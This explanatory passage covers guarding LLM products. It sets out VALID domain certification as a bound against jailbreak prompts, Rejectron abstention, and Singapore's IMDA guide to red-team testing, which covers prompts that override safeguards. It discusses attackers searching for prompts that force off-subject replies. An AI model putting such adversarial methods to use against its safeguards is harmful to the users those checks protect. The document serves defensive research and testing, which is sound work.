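### A bound that holds for every prompt

A reminder is only more text in the model's input, and another prompt may override it. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm, VALID, that instead limits what the system can output, whatever the input. VALID uses two models. A large general model $L$ writes the replies, and a much smaller guide model $G$, trained only on text about the product's subject, calculates how likely it would be to write the same reply.

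The guide never sees the user's prompt, so the prompt can't manipulate it directly. For a prompt $x$, VALID works as follows:

1. The large model writes a reply $y$, which has $N$ tokens.
2. VALID compares the probabilities that the two models give the reply, and accepts it if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN.$$

3. If the reply fails, the large model tries again, up to $T$ times in all. If every attempt fails, the system abstains.

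The developer chooses $k$, and a lower value makes the filter stricter. Multiplying by $N$ accounts for length, because the gap between the two models' probabilities grows with every token.

The guarantee follows almost directly from the acceptance rule. A reply can get through only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, and the large model has at most $T$ chances to write it. The probability that the whole system $M$ produces the reply therefore satisfies

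$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y).$$

The prompt $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. The results that rule out a complete check of an arbitrary model don't prevent this, since VALID doesn't require knowledge of how the large model behaves.

Suppose a health chatbot uses $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, and the large model gives each token of a 20-token reply a probability of 0.1. For a reply about health, the guide might give each token 0.05. The ratio is 2 per token, whose logarithm is 1, so VALID accepts the reply. For a reply about tax fraud, the guide might give each token only 0.01. The ratio is then 10 per token, with a logarithm of about 3.3, and VALID rejects it. The bound for the tax reply is

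$$2^{40} \times 0.01^{20} = 0.04^{20} \approx 10^{-28}.$$

An attacker could look for a prompt that makes the large model certain to write the tax reply. That would raise the ratio to 100 per token, and VALID would still reject the reply. Raising the probability of an off-subject reply moves it further above the acceptance limit.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. With $k$ set so that VALID rejected 10% of on-subject samples, the bound was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of off-subject samples. The medical guide had 184 million parameters, and the large model had eight billion.

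Stricter limits make VALID reject more correct answers. On a medical benchmark, the large model alone answered 73.4% of questions correctly. Emde and colleagues then counted an answer only if it was correct and VALID accepted a written-out version of it. The score fell to 66.7% when they required a bound of $10^{-5}$ for every reply in their off-subject test set, and to 47.7% with a bound of $10^{-10}$.

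### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to each reply separately, but people can word an off-subject answer in an enormous number of ways. Adding up the bounds for all off-subject replies of $N$ tokens gives

$$T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(F_N),$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the chance that the guide writes any of them. In the tax example, $2^{40}$ is about a trillion. The total says nothing unless the guide writes off-subject replies of that length less than about once in a trillion attempts, which is far too rare to check by sampling.

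Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate this total. They instead report the worst bound in a finite set of off-subject replies, so part of the certificate still depends on a test set, although that set contains replies rather than prompts.

They also give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-subject reply a year, for which they recommend a bound of about $10^{-9}$. At roughly 315 million requests a year, that bound is low enough for one particular reply. But if 1,000 different replies each had that bound, it would allow up to about 315 off-subject replies a year in total, though the actual number could be lower.

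The bounds are weak for short replies. With the numbers above, the bound for a two-token off-subject reply is $0.04^2$, or about one in 600. The guide also can't link a reply to its question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a good answer from a tax chatbot about filing returns, but the same reply would pass if someone asked how often to shower. Training the large model to repeat the subject in its answers would help.

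The most serious gap is that VALID can keep a chatbot off other subjects but can't make its medical advice safe. A small model trained on medical text can have trouble telling a wrong dose of a real medicine from a right one, and Emde and colleagues say that their guides probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

### Abstaining when the training data leave room for doubt

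VALID abstains when a reply looks unlike text on the product's subject. A classifier can also abstain when its training examples don't determine the answer, and for simple yes-or-no questions this gives a guarantee that holds for any test inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that the guarantee holds even when an attacker who knows everything about the classifier chooses the inputs.

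Suppose a vaccine stays usable within some unknown range of storage temperatures. In the training examples, vaccines stored between 3 and 7 degrees were fine, and those stored at 0 and 12 degrees were spoiled. Every range that fits these examples includes 5 degrees and excludes −40, so a classifier can answer for both, although −40 is far from the training data. Some of the ranges include 10 degrees and others don't, so the classifier should abstain at 10.

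The general algorithm, called Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs:

1. Train a rule $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. Abstain on every input where $c$ and $h$ disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule remains.

This works because the true rule fits the training examples and disagrees with $h$ on exactly the remaining test inputs where $h$ is wrong. If there were still many such inputs, the search should have found a disagreement and continued.

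Let $P$ be the distribution of the training inputs and $Q$ that of the test inputs. With high probability,

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[\text{abstain}] + \Pr_{x \sim Q}[\text{wrong answer}] \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs. The number $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the possible rules are. It is 2 for temperature ranges.

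This protection takes many more examples than ordinary learning, in which the test inputs resemble the training data and the error is roughly $d/n$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 1% with $d = 2$ takes 200 examples in ordinary learning and 20,000 with this protection.

The other drawback is that nothing limits how often the classifier abstains on unfamiliar inputs. If 30% of test inputs are entirely new in kind and the rest are like the training data, it may abstain on all of that 30%. If all the inputs are new, it may never answer. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstentions can unfairly affect groups missing from the training data, and recommend collecting more varied data in such cases.

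A chatbot violates several of the theorem's assumptions. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that the guarantee applies only to yes-or-no classification. Two good chatbots will word most answers differently, so abstaining whenever they disagree would leave almost no answers. The theorem also assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Large neural networks can represent so many rules that Arvan's objection applies again, and an algorithm that considered every rule consistent with the training data would hardly ever reply.

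It is also awkward that the algorithm needs a batch of test inputs, because users expect an answer at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running it afterwards, for example as a daily check that marks suspicious items for inspection.

A developer could apply the idea to a yes-or-no part of the product by training several guard models and having the product abstain when they disagree. But a handful of models can't represent every rule that fits the data. The five guard models that Feng and colleagues trained tended to give similar scores, so they might often be wrong on the same inputs. The OOD detectors in the same study flag unfamiliar conversations without relying on disagreement between models, but they have no comparable guarantee.

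### Singapore's guide to testing applications

An assistant that stays on its subject can still give dangerous answers about it, so its makers have to test those answers directly. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency, asks product teams to consider five risks:

- false or invented information;
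- unfair decisions about people or organisations;
- undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with crime;
- leaks of sensitive data;
- prompts designed to override the product's safeguards.

Teams decide which risks matter for their product and set a pass mark before testing. If the product is limited to one subject, they check that it answers questions on that subject correctly and declines others. IMDA recommends testing with off-topic requests that are close to the product's subject, such as asking a flight-booking assistant to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket. Customers might well send such requests, so they are probably better tests than exam questions about fractions.

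A subject filter would also let through questions that are on topic but have no answer in the product's documents. KnowOrNot, a free tool that the guide describes, builds questions from a product's documents, removes the relevant information one piece at a time, and checks whether the model responds that it doesn't know.

The guide distinguishes the application from the model inside it. An application may also have a system prompt, input and output filters, and a collection of documents that it searches for each answer. Teams first test the whole product as a user would see it, then test the parts to find the cause of any failures. IMDA recommends testing the parts even when the answers look right, because an application can give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong documents.

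A model's good test results may not hold for a product that uses it. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data, adding document search or slightly changing the system prompt made models less safe. A product can also be safer than its model, since a filter may catch what the model misses. Yet much of the current work on AI testing concerns the models, according to the *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025), which describes tests of 17 organisations' applications.

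Goh and colleagues at Singapore's government technology agency tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones. They made the harder prompts by applying attack templates to the basic set, which works out at 21 versions of each. The harder prompts may therefore add much less evidence than 33,600 unrelated prompts would. Goh and colleagues add that a poor score doesn't always rule out a release, because measures such as requiring users to log in can reduce the danger.

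IMDA's guide suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Even if the prompts were a random sample of real use, passing all 50 would leave an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, and passing all 200 would leave 1.5%. Testing 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with about 63% confidence, not the 99.99% stated in the guide. Reaching 99.99% would take roughly 92,000 prompts.

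There is no universal pass mark. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, IMDA recommends allowing no failures on the test set, but acknowledges that the product may still fail in rare cases. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, requires 95% safe replies by default. A chatbot could give unsafe replies to 80 of Litmus's 1,600 prompts and still pass, although even one failure on a high-stakes subject should be investigated.

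IMDA tells teams to repeat the tests after any significant change, including a new model, system prompt or feature. It leaves methods for testing agents to future versions. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists a separate framework for using agents responsibly, and Singapore added real-world case studies to that framework in May 2026.
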